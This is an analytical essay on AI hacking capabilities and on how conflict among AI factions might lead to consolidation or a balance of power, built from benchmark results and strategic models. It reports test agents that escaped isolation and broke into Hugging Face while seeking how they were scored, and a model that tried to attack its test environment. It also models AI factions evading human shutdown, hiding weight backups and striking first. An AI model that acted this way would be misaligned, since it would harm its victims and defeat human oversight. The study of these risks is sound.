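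AISI also measures the tasks that models can complete by how long they would take a human expert. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. They also reached the limit of the measure, since it includes only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

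Nobody monitored the simulated networks, and the tests did not penalize a model for actions that would have set off an alarm. Detection matters a lot in a 32-step attack, since a defender with only a 5% chance of noticing each step would stop about four attacks in five.

### A hardened network

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security controls. Its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in. They spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The models had to gain administrative control over the research section of a fictional company, starting without any login credentials.

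| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its record of 12 successes in 12 attempts doesn't mean that it would always succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 80% would match that record about 7% of the time.

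The two Astra models attacked the same network, so the fall in median cost from $429 to $168 shows how much cheaper an attack can become while the defense stays the same. The test didn't measure the other half of the offense-defense balance, which is how much the network's owner would have to spend to bring the cost of an attack back up.

Some ways of making the network harder to attack may take little effort. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the test's limits. Automated protection was running on the machines, but no security team or defending AI responded to alarms. The institute had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from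 outside.

The costs in the table leave out some of a real attacker's expenses. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute's warning that a real attacker would also have to gain initial access and avoid or outpace any security team. But the institute considers its results a minimum, because better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them.

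Real networks may be easier or harder to attack than Zero Energy. They often have security teams, but also careless users and old equipment, which Zero Energy lacks. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He also said the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

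### What OpenAI's Critical rating means

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for cyber capability, Critical, which no earlier model had received. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a model qualifies if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attack code for them
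- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

The rating describes what a model can do with the right tools and access, not how often an attack would succeed or what it would cost. OpenAI's evidence includes a series of flaws that Astra found in a well-protected browser. Astra could combine them to run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a prepared file. It also found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of a well-protected operating system.

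The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on its evaluation, tested Astra on current software and hardware without planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Irregular assigned these labels by predicted difficulty, and they are only a rough guide, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

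Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with the Critical rating, but Irregular and OpenAI tested different targets and may mean different things by "hardened". For example, Irregular turned off a layer of browser protection in one test, while OpenAI says Astra got past that kind of protection in OpenAI's own testing.

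Irregular also tested how well the models avoid detection and found almost no progress. Astra succeeded in 52% of these tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51%, although Astra was better at everything else. AI may therefore have helped attackers find flaws and gain access much more than it has helped them stay hidden. However, this compares two models on a small set of tasks.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

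In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

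The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI found out on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. The victim of a hostile attacker usually can't count on the attacker's help with containment, because the attacker has no reason to stop.

OpenAI later built a test in which models could attack the systems around them instead of solving a very hard task. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack in 56% of cases. Astra never tried, even though it is better at hacking. A model's ability to attack is therefore separate from its readiness to attack, much like the two thresholds Cederman lowered together. But OpenAI designed the test, and Astra's result doesn't show that it would behave as well elsewhere.

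Other attacks have involved human hackers who used AI. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget says some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) refers to reports that suspected Chinese hackers used autonomous AI against several government organizations in an Asian country. Booz Allen is a consultancy calling for more investment in this field, so its claims deserve some caution.

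These cases show that hackers use AI against governments, but they are weak evidence of how AI affects the offense-defense balance. "AI-assisted" can mean that a model wrote a few convincing emails or that it ran most of the operation. We also don't know how many similar attacks failed or what the successful ones cost.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested how well automated systems find and repair software flaws. In the final in August 2025, systems from seven teams searched widely used open-source software for flaws the organizers had planted. They found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 fixes for such flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task.

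Writing a fix can therefore be cheap too. But the $152 combines the cost of finding flaws with the cost of repairing them, so we can't tell from it which is falling faster. The contest ended when a system submitted a working fix, but in real life somebody then has to check the fix, release it and install it on every affected machine.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. According to NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, the model has already found thousands of serious flaws. We can't tell from that figure how many have been fixed.

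Defenders don't need the best model to find flaws. AISI had several models attack a copy of its own systems, and each found something worth fixing. *When AI leaves the lab* reports that when British government teams scanned their code with AI, many of the best and nearly best models did about equally well if the process was well designed. The teams got the strongest results by giving models narrow tasks, and they kept human experts involved in anything important.

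Installing fixes takes much longer. Verizon's 2025 data breach report looked at flaws that attackers were already exploiting in devices that connect company networks to the internet. Organizations fully fixed only about 54% of these flaws during the year, and the median time to do so was 32 days.

Such delays matter more if attackers get faster. Suppose attackers study a developer's published fix to work out what the flaw was and how to exploit it, while the number of machines without the fix halves at regular intervals. The table shows how many machines are still vulnerable when the first attack comes.

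| Time until the first attack | Halves every 32 days | Halves every 7 days | Halves every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 65% | 14% | Almost none |
| 5 days | 90% | 61% | 3% |
| 1 day | 98% | 91% | 50% |

In an invented example, attackers need 20 days to prepare and defenders halve the number of vulnerable machines every 32 days, so about 65% of those machines are still vulnerable when the attackers are ready. If AI cuts the attackers' preparation to one day, defenders would have to halve the number about every 1.6 days to keep the share at 65%. Halving it every six hours would leave about 6% vulnerable. The example shows why Haigh advises organizations to fix flaws within hours rather than days.

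AI could also slow down repairs by finding more flaws than organizations can handle. OECD's *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026) reports that the NCSC has told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of urgent updates. Incomplete repairs are also a problem. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes how one model saved time and money by building on another model's earlier break-in.

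Finding flaws has probably become cheaper faster than repairing them has, if repairing includes installing the fix on every machine. The cost of attacking Zero Energy fell by 61% from one Astra model to the next, and Irregular also found that Astra's successful attacks cost much less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token. There is no sign of a similar fall in the time or cost of installing fixes. But nobody seems to have measured both finding and repairing flaws over the same period, and Verizon's figures predate the newest models. AI could also speed up installation by testing updates and monitoring the results.

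The ability to find flaws easily may matter less once both sides have it. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defense think tank, suggests that the advantage would then shift to areas where people still contribute, such as rare skills, attacks on physical equipment and the use of insiders. Stuxnet already depended on all three.

### The gap between leading and trailing models

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, which also makes its safeguards easy to remove. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two of the best, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

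The estimated lag depends on the type of task. On short exercises, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On The Last Ones, which tests long attacks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the leaders in cyber tasks. DeepSeek's model was therefore probably more than seven months behind on long attacks.

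The gap in time between models can shrink without the gap in ability shrinking. If the length of tasks that leading models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, they can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as a model 4 to 7 months behind can. If it doubles every three months, they can complete tasks 2.5 to 5 times as long. On Zero Energy, an extreme case, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and its successor always did. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the recent jumps. Haigh nevertheless expects open models with abilities similar to Astra's during 2027.

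Trailing models can be much cheaper. A full run on the simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model 71 times for the price of one run with Opus. If each run had a 2% chance of success, there would be a 76% chance that at least one of the 71 succeeded. But if the model lacks a skill that the attack requires, running it more often won't help.

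A lead in ability is different from the offense-defense balance. Two rivals with identical models have no lead over each other, but attacking could still take fewer or more resources than defending. Fearon made the same distinction about Germany's tanks.

How much a lead in AI protects a defender depends on whether a weaker attacker can find anything the defender missed. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* describes a hypothetical defending AI that finds and blocks a million ways to attack, and a weaker attacking AI that finds only a thousand. The attacker has no way in if the defender has found all of those thousand, but if both search at random, the defender may have missed one.

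Suppose the defender has blocked 99.9% of possible ways in. Even an attacker who is far behind has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works by trying a thousand at random. If the attack needs three working ways in, the chance falls to 8%. As in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defender is safer if an attack needs several flaws or if both sides search in similar ways.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

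*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) compared AI attack and defense directly in 23 matches between two teams, each with one attacking and one defending agent, all based on Claude Sonnet 4. The teams received identical machines with security flaws, and each had 15 minutes to protect its own machine and break into the other team's. The defending agents had full administrative access to their machine, while the attacking agents knew only their target's address.

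| What counts as success | Teams that succeeded, out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Attack: gaining access to the other team's machine | 13 (28%) |
| Defense: fixing at least one flaw | 25 (54%) |
| Defense: fixing a flaw and keeping the machine's services running | 11 (24%) |
| Defense: all of this, and the attacker never gets in | 7 (15%) |

Defense did significantly better than attack when judged by the easiest standard. That advantage disappeared when defenders also had to keep services running, as an organization would need them to, and many failed to do so.

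Balassone and colleagues found no significant difference between attack and defense under the stricter standards and see this as evidence against the claim that AI favors attackers. But with only 46 teams, a considerable difference could easily go unnoticed. The attack and defense rates also aren't direct opposites, because a team can fix one flaw and still lose its machine through another, and a machine can stay safe because the attacker isn't very good. In 12 of the 23 matches, neither team won.

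*Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, describes similar contests in which every agent used the same model but some received extra guidance based on game theory. Giving this guidance only to the attacking agent didn't make up for an unguided defense. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) matched different models against each other for 20 minutes. GPT-5 won on four of ten machines and its opponent, alias1, on two.

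*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to a realistic contest. It tested an AI attacker on simulated networks with and without AI defenders, which strengthened the machines' settings, watched for intruders and responded during the attack. The attacker's success rates ranged from 41% to 100% without defenders and from 0% to 55% with them.

On two of the networks, with 6 and 30 machines, the best defensive setup reduced the attacker's success rate from 100% to zero. In a simulation of a military intelligence network, the attacker captured all 16 machines without defenses and none with them. On a company network, the attacker still got through, but it took three times as long and captured 45% fewer machines. These results support the suspicion that tests on undefended networks overstate attackers' strength.

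The study also tested a smaller model, alias2-mini. As an attacker, it captured nothing on one set of networks and only 1 of 27 targets on another network. But as a defender on the first set, it stopped as many attacks as the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6. Defense was apparently easier than attack there, perhaps because a defender can change the settings of its own machines before the attacker reaches them. The small model failed to defend the company network, though. It detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 had, but it didn't replace stolen passwords and it locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as it took without a defender.

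The company Alias Robotics, which develops the software that ran the agents, led the 2025 matches and the 2026 study. Its 2025 paper encourages defenders to adopt such tools, so an independent replication would be valuable. The 2026 study also mainly measures captured targets and machines, which can't show whether the network's ordinary users could still do their work. Many of the defenders in the 15-minute matches had failed to keep that work possible.

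No test so far has let AI attackers and defenders with equal resources compete for months over something the winner could keep. In a short match, the defender doesn't have to deal with new flaws from software updates, and the attacker doesn't have to stay hidden for long. Neither side can learn from one attack and prepare for the next. A captured machine also earns the attacker only points. The attacker can't use it to run more attackers, and its owner can't take it back a week later.

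## What would set the balance between AI factions

As far as anyone knows, AI factions have never fought each other over resources. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 worked together, and the published contests between AI attackers and defenders were exercises. Any prediction of how such a conflict would go therefore relies on argument and on extrapolation from human hackers, laboratory tests and wars between states. Much of the relevant literature is about governments racing to build AI, and its conclusions may not apply to AI systems that act for themselves.

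### What a faction would hold

An AI system needs computing hardware and model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. A faction would also need credentials, the passwords and keys that let it use other machines, and money for electricity and services. And it would need people to do what software can't, such as replacing a broken chip. A break-in would affect each of these differently:

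| What a faction holds | What an attacker could get over a network | What the victim could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The use of it | Unplug it or wipe it, if someone on the victim's side can reach it |
| Weights | A copy | Keep running its own copies, unless the attacker deletes them all |
| Credentials | Access to whatever they open | Cancel them |
| Money | The money itself | Little, if nobody can reverse the transfer |
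| Human cooperation | Help from people who mistake the attacker for the victim | Warn them |

A government that steals a rival's model gets a capable tool, but an AI faction that runs a rival's stolen weights may create another copy of the rival, with the rival's goals. To benefit from the theft, the faction would have to retrain the model, restrict it to narrow tasks, or study it for weaknesses.

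### How large a lead a break-in needs

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The polarity problem*, measure a lead in time. In their model, the first powerful AI system to appear starts to prepare an attack, and the second starts to prepare a defense when it appears. If $t_A$ is the time needed to prepare the attack, $t_D$ the time needed to prepare the defense and $t_{lag}$ the gap between the two systems, the first one wins if

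$$t_A < t_{lag} + t_D$$

Suppose the second system appears 120 days after the first and needs 30 days to prepare its defense. It is then safe from day 150, so it survives only if the attack takes more than 150 days to prepare. If the attack takes 10 days, even an instant defense would be too late.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also let the times vary randomly. If the lag averages 60 units of time, the attack 6 and the defense 3, a single winner is practically certain. If the lag averages 15 and the attack 30, while the defense still averages 3, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3%.

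In recent tests, leading AI models are months ahead of their rivals and can break into a hardened network in hours. These results seem to point to a single winner if, as the model assumes, the second system is defenseless until it has caught up. But its owners can fix flaws and watch their network long before that, and in one study a small AI model protected some networks as well as a much more capable one did. If the defender in the example started 145 days early, it would be ready on day 5, before the 10-day attack. On the other hand, the model treats a finished defense as permanent, while real software keeps acquiring new flaws.

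The number of rivals also matters. An attacker that wants to be the only survivor has to beat them all. If it has a 90% chance of beating each of ten rivals, and the outcomes are independent, it has only about a 35% chance of beating all ten. Each faction also has more potential attackers to fear when there are more rivals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that both facts favor defending over attacking, especially if nobody is sure who is ahead.

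### Running on captured hardware

Returns to conquest could be higher for AI factions than for any human empire. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI systems are easy to duplicate, so developers can spread the cost of training one over millions of copies. A victorious faction could install copies of itself on captured machines right away, whereas human conquerors have to find loyal governors. In the simulated chiefdoms of Gavrilets and his coauthors, large polities broke up when their chiefs died. Copies of one model don't need an heir, but they might still develop different goals if the faction retrained them for different jobs, which would make something like secession possible again.

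The victor's gain also depends on how long it can keep using the machines it captures. If a chip has 1,000 days of useful life left and the victor keeps it for 800, the usable share is 80%. If the owner's staff take it back after 200 days, the share is 20%.

Chip design could lower the share further. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) discusses chips that check their location and need a license to keep working. The aim is to keep chips away from smugglers and hostile states, but the same features could leave a conqueror with hardware it can't use. They could also help an attacker, because a faction that took over the licensing system could switch off its rivals' chips without breaking into their data centers.

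The share of captured resources that a faction can use determines how much stronger each victory makes it. A faction with 100 units of resources that conquers five rivals of the same size ends with 500 units if it can use 80% of what it captures, but with 200 if it can use 20%. If defenders fight at triple strength, the next 100-unit rival fights as if it had 300, so the faction can expect to win only in the first case.

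### Exposure, retaliation and human shutdown

An attack can reveal the attacker's methods and even its existence. The victim may strike back, perhaps from copies the attacker missed, and other factions may decide that the attacker is a danger to them too.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, give a reason to expect less retaliation. Advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and patterns of communication, so the victim might not know whom to blame. If retaliation would do 50 units of damage to the attacker, but the victim identifies the attacker only 40% of the time, the expected damage is 20 units. A faction could also frame one rival for an attack on another and let the two fight.

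Humans could do the most damage to AI factions, as long as humans control the buildings and the power supply. If they respond to fighting between AI systems by shutting down every system involved, both sides lose and the factions that stayed out gain. People would then resemble the outsiders who cut hegemonies short in Levine and Modica's model. But people may come to depend on the strongest faction, for example because it runs their hospitals' computers, and hesitate to shut it down.

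The threat of a shutdown can also provoke an attack. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models this as a game in which an AI system either stays peaceful or fights, and the human authorities either trust it or try to shut it down first. If the AI system has an incentive to fight, the only equilibrium is conflict. Otherwise peace is possible, but it depends partly on what each side expects of the other. With several AI systems, one might strike early to gain an advantage over another and draw the rest into the fight.

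### Networks and physical access

Distance hardly weakens an attack over a network, since a message can cross the world in a fraction of a second. Differences in software are a better equivalent of the mountains that hinder attacks between states. A faction may find it easier to attack a rival on another continent that runs the same software as it does than a nearby rival that runs unfamiliar software.

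Physical distance matters again once the attacker wants to keep what it has taken. Somebody has to guard the data center, repair the machines and stop the former owner's staff from cutting the power. Even if a faction could attack anywhere, it could therefore hold only the places where it had robots or human allies to do this work.

Destroying hardware also requires physical access or missiles. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the data centers used to develop leading models are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily. Wildeford and Delaney had earlier suggested that a determined developer might build underground, spread its work over many sites, or rebuild what it loses. A faction that only needs to survive could spread out further than one training a new model.

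Strong network defenses wouldn't necessarily make a world of AI factions more stable. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could deter each other only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. In Cederman's simulation, too, fewer states survived when defense was very strong.

### When an attack pays

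These quantities can be combined in one condition. Let $p$ be the chance that an attack captures the target, $R$ the value of what the target holds, $k$ the share of it that the attacker can use, $c$ the cost of attacking and $L$ the additional loss if the attack fails. On average, the attack pays if

$$pkR > c + (1-p)L$$

Suppose $p = 0.3$, $R = 100$, $c = 5$ and $L = 20$. The right side is then $5 + 0.7 \times 20 = 19$. If the attacker can use 80% of what it captures, the left side is 24 and the attack gains 5. If it can use only 20%, the left side is 6 and the attack loses 13. The attacker's ability to break in is the same in both cases. The next table changes one of the other inputs at a time.

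| Change | Average gain if 80% is usable | Average gain if 20% is usable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | −13 |
| Attacking costs nothing | 10 | −8 |
| The chance of capture doubles to 60% | 35 | −1 |
| The loss on failure doubles to 40 | −9 | −27 |

The falling prices and rising success rates in AI hacking tests mostly concern $c$ and $p$. With a usable share of 20%, neither a free attack nor a doubled chance of capture would make attacking worthwhile, though both together would. We can therefore learn little about conquest from those tests unless we also know what attackers could keep. But the numbers in the table are invented, so we can't use it to judge which input would matter most in practice.

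The condition also leaves out the value of eliminating a rival. If eliminating the target were worth another 44 to the attacker, apart from anything it captured, the attacker would gain from attacking even with a usable share of 20%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this motive would be strong, because a surviving rival could interfere with the attacker's goals or attack first later.

Peace can be dangerous as well. Suppose a faction expects a 75% chance that humans will shut it down if it does nothing, a loss of the same 20, and expects a successful attack to remove this danger. On average, it would then lose 15 by doing nothing and only 13 by attacking, even with a usable share of 20%, so it attacks.

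### One flaw, many rivals

AI factions might all run the same operating system, so a single flaw could expose all of them, whereas kingdoms rarely share the same weakness in their walls. Hammond and colleagues list similarity among AI systems as a reason many of them could fail at once. Factions descended from the same base model may also share weaknesses in the model itself, such as inputs that reliably mislead it.

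Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of being able to break into each of ten rivals. It captures three on average, whether or not they share their flaws, but the range of outcomes is very different:

| | Captures none | Captures all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Each rival has its own flaws | 3% | About 1 in 170,000 |
| All rivals share the same flaws | 70% | 30% |

Shared software could therefore remove most of the protection that a large number of rivals provides. It also makes the average offense-defense balance, which is the same in both rows, a poor guide to consolidation, because consolidation depends on how much the rivals' defenses have in common.

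An attacker that runs the same software as its targets has to fix a shared flaw in its own systems before exploiting it, and a rival that notices the fix may work out what it was for. The first victim to detect the attack can also warn the others, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect such warnings to come too late for many targets because defenders are often slow to install fixes.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), the AI safety research institute MIRI's critique of the MAIM plan for deterrence by sabotage, gives reasons to worry less about a single attack destroying everything. AI hardware is spread out, differs in design and belongs to different organizations. Operators would probably notice an attack and stop it before it reached most of the machines, by turning off the power if necessary. This argument applies better to attacks that destroy chips than to attacks that take over the software running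 on them, because very different machines often run the same software.

### Coming back after a defeat

In most conquest models, a defeated state is permanently eliminated. But an AI faction could survive the loss of all its hardware if it had hidden a copy of its weights on an offline machine. MIRI similarly notes that developers can go back to an earlier saved version of a model if someone sabotages its training.

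The number of active factions could depend heavily on how often defeated ones come back. Suppose each active faction has a 30% chance per year of being knocked out, and each defeated one has a 10% chance of coming back. In the long run, a quarter of all factions are active at any time, or 5 out of 20. If the chance of a comeback is 30%, half of them are active. If defeat is permanent, the number keeps falling. A system could therefore keep several active factions even when offense has a strong advantage, as long as defeated factions kept returning.

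The 10% might be too optimistic. Weights on a disk can't do anything until someone loads them onto a computer, so a faction without hardware would depend on human helpers or on a timer that nobody has found. The returning copy would also lack every security fix released since it went offline, and it would start with few resources while the victor had been growing. The victor would also have a strong reason to look for backups.

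A faction's ability to recover from attacks matters even when no attack defeats it completely. In one RAND analysis of competition between firms and between countries, those that lose the race to advanced AI may pull ahead later if they are better at withstanding and recovering from disruption. The advantage of this resilience grows as AI risks become more severe and spread more easily. If the same is true of AI factions, a resilient faction could outlast one that attacks faster.

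### Whether the first to pull ahead takes everything

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that the first AI system to greatly exceed human abilities might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. It could then form what he calls a singleton, a world order with only one effective decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton formed this way would be a hegemony, but the term also covers something like a world government.

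His argument depends on progress speeding up. In an example that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to a "crossover point", and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before its closest rival reaches the crossover point. The faster progress is, the larger the gap in ability that a six-month lead produces. If ability doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable.

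Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein object that such a speedup makes no difference in their model, because the outcome depends only on the lag and the times needed for attack and defense. They concede that it could matter if the chance of winning depended on the two sides' relative abilities. That assumption seems more realistic, since a system 64 times as capable should also need less time to prepare an attack, so Bostrom's argument is stronger.

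Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the first superintelligence would dominate. There may be no sudden jump in ability, and until 2025 China was only about six months behind the United States. Rivals might steal the leading model. Countries could also protect their nuclear weapons well enough to keep deterring a more advanced opponent. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of a few months could become overwhelming once AI systems do all the research on their successors. Nuclear deterrence wouldn't help a faction without nuclear weapons, and stealing the leading model would help only if the faction could change the model's goals.

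Even a decisive lead produces hegemony only if its owner uses it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for several years in the 1940s, but it didn't try to conquer the world. Walker, in *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on a chapter of Bostrom's book, attributes this to human considerations and thinks that a dominant AI system might face few such barriers. If he is right about the 1940s, the American decision rule mattered more than an enormous offensive advantage. But the United States had only a few bombs at first, so the losses it could expect in such a war may explain part of its restraint.

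### Sabotage without conquest

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to stop a leader before it gets that far. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that tries to dominate others through AI must expect them to sabotage its project. Rivals could start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centers. The threat is supposed to deter states from trying.

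This plan bears on the hypothesis about consolidation because easy attacks preserve a plural system under it. The saboteur captures nothing, so $k$ is zero, but weaker states can hold back a stronger one. Easier attacks also help preserve a plural system in Levine and Modica's formula, because they make a hegemon more likely to lose land. An offensive advantage that lets attackers destroy things but not keep them could therefore have the opposite effect from one that lets them conquer.

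Critics doubt that sabotage would do enough damage. MIRI expects it to delay AI projects without stopping them. In the strategy exercises its essay describes, the two countries sabotaged each other and kept making progress, but more slowly. If each successful operation sets the victim back two months, a country that is six months behind needs three successes to catch up. If the leader succeeds just as often, the gap stays at six months.

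It is also unclear when a state should strike, because AI improves gradually and rivals may not be able to see inside a project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that deterrence by sabotage would be stable only if each side had enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply, argue that the threat may not deter a state, because giving up its AI program would leave it about as badly off as having the program destroyed.

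Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage is useful even if it only slows a rival down, because it allows more time for negotiation and forces the rival to spend money on protection. They also think comparisons with nuclear deterrence are misplaced, because a saboteur acts before the rival becomes too strong and so doesn't have to survive a first strike or find out who attacked it. This answers some of the critics well, but the saboteur still needs a way to see what the rival is doing.

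That problem would probably be worse among AI factions. States can watch for enormous data centers, but a faction spread over thousands of rented or hijacked machines would be much harder to find. Its rivals might not know how strong it was until it attacked.

Other researchers would rather make AI systems harder to damage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to human-level AI, without trying to win the race or slow it down. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. By contrast, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a serious escalation.

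The two approaches conflict because the same defenses can protect a weak faction from conquest and a leader from sabotage. Which factions are hard to attack may therefore matter more than how strong defense is on average. Several factions should survive if only the weaker ones are hard to attack, but if only the leader is hard to attack, it can grow undisturbed and then attack the others.

### Whether agreements could hold

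If fighting destroys resources, both sides should prefer a deal. In the example with a usable share of 80%, the attacker gains 5 on average, while the victim has a 30% chance of losing 100. Any payment between 5 and 30 would leave both better off than an attack. Hammond and colleagues would count such an attack as conflict, which they define broadly as an outcome that could have been better for some parties without being worse for any. They warn that giving each AI system goals that match its owner's isn't enough to prevent conflict, because the owners' interests may clash.

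Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that AI rivals could make such deals. They rely on Fearon's 1995 argument that war can be rational if the parties hide what they know about their strength or can't trust each other to keep an agreement. Suppose the victim pays 10. The attacker can take the money and still gain $0.3 \times 0.8 \times 90 - 19 = 2.6$ by attacking for the remaining 90, so a victim who foresees this has no reason to pay.

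In this case, a modest penalty of 3, perhaps from other factions ending trade with the attacker, would be enough to make it keep the agreement. If the chance of capture were 60%, the two might agree on a payment of 40, and the penalty would then have to be about 16. An agreement can therefore prevent attacks when the offense-defense balance makes them only slightly profitable, but the penalty must grow as offense gets stronger.

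AI systems might find it easier than states to prove that they will keep a promise. They could show each other their source code or, as *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests for systems based on language models, commit themselves to shared values. But a system might claim principles it doesn't have, or a faction might show its rivals one version of itself and run another. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how a country with powerful AI could promise not to dominate others, lists verifying such claims as an unsolved technical problem. Even an honest promise might fail, because current training methods sometimes fail to make models behave as intended.

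An outside authority could enforce an agreement only if it knew what the parties had agreed to. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) addresses this difficulty and introduces a test of whether self-interested AI agents cooperate when they bargain over several resources. Contracts suit agents that answer to a court, but factions in open conflict with humans would need another enforcer, and the strongest candidate might be the faction that the others fear most.

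Reputation may not be a good substitute. According to *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), competition rewards cooperation only under certain conditions, which AI use often violates. AI systems can interact anonymously, and their owners can retrain them or hide behind shell companies. A faction that broke its word could likewise return under a new name.

The ability to make binding commitments can also make things worse, because an AI system that can bind itself to keep a promise can bind itself to carry out a threat. Hammond and colleagues list extortion and mistaken commitments among the risks, and one of their suggestions is to limit AI systems' power to commit themselves.

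### Joint defense by warning

Joint defense may be easier to organize among AI factions than among states. A state has to risk its army to help a victim, but a faction can help by telling the others about a security flaw, and it still has the information afterwards.

Suppose an attacker uses the same flaw against ten rivals in turn, and each has a 20% chance of noticing the attack and stopping it. If nobody shares warnings, the attacker captures eight on average. If the first to notice warns the rest and they fix the flaw immediately, the average falls below four. The technology is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether the rivals share warnings and act on them.

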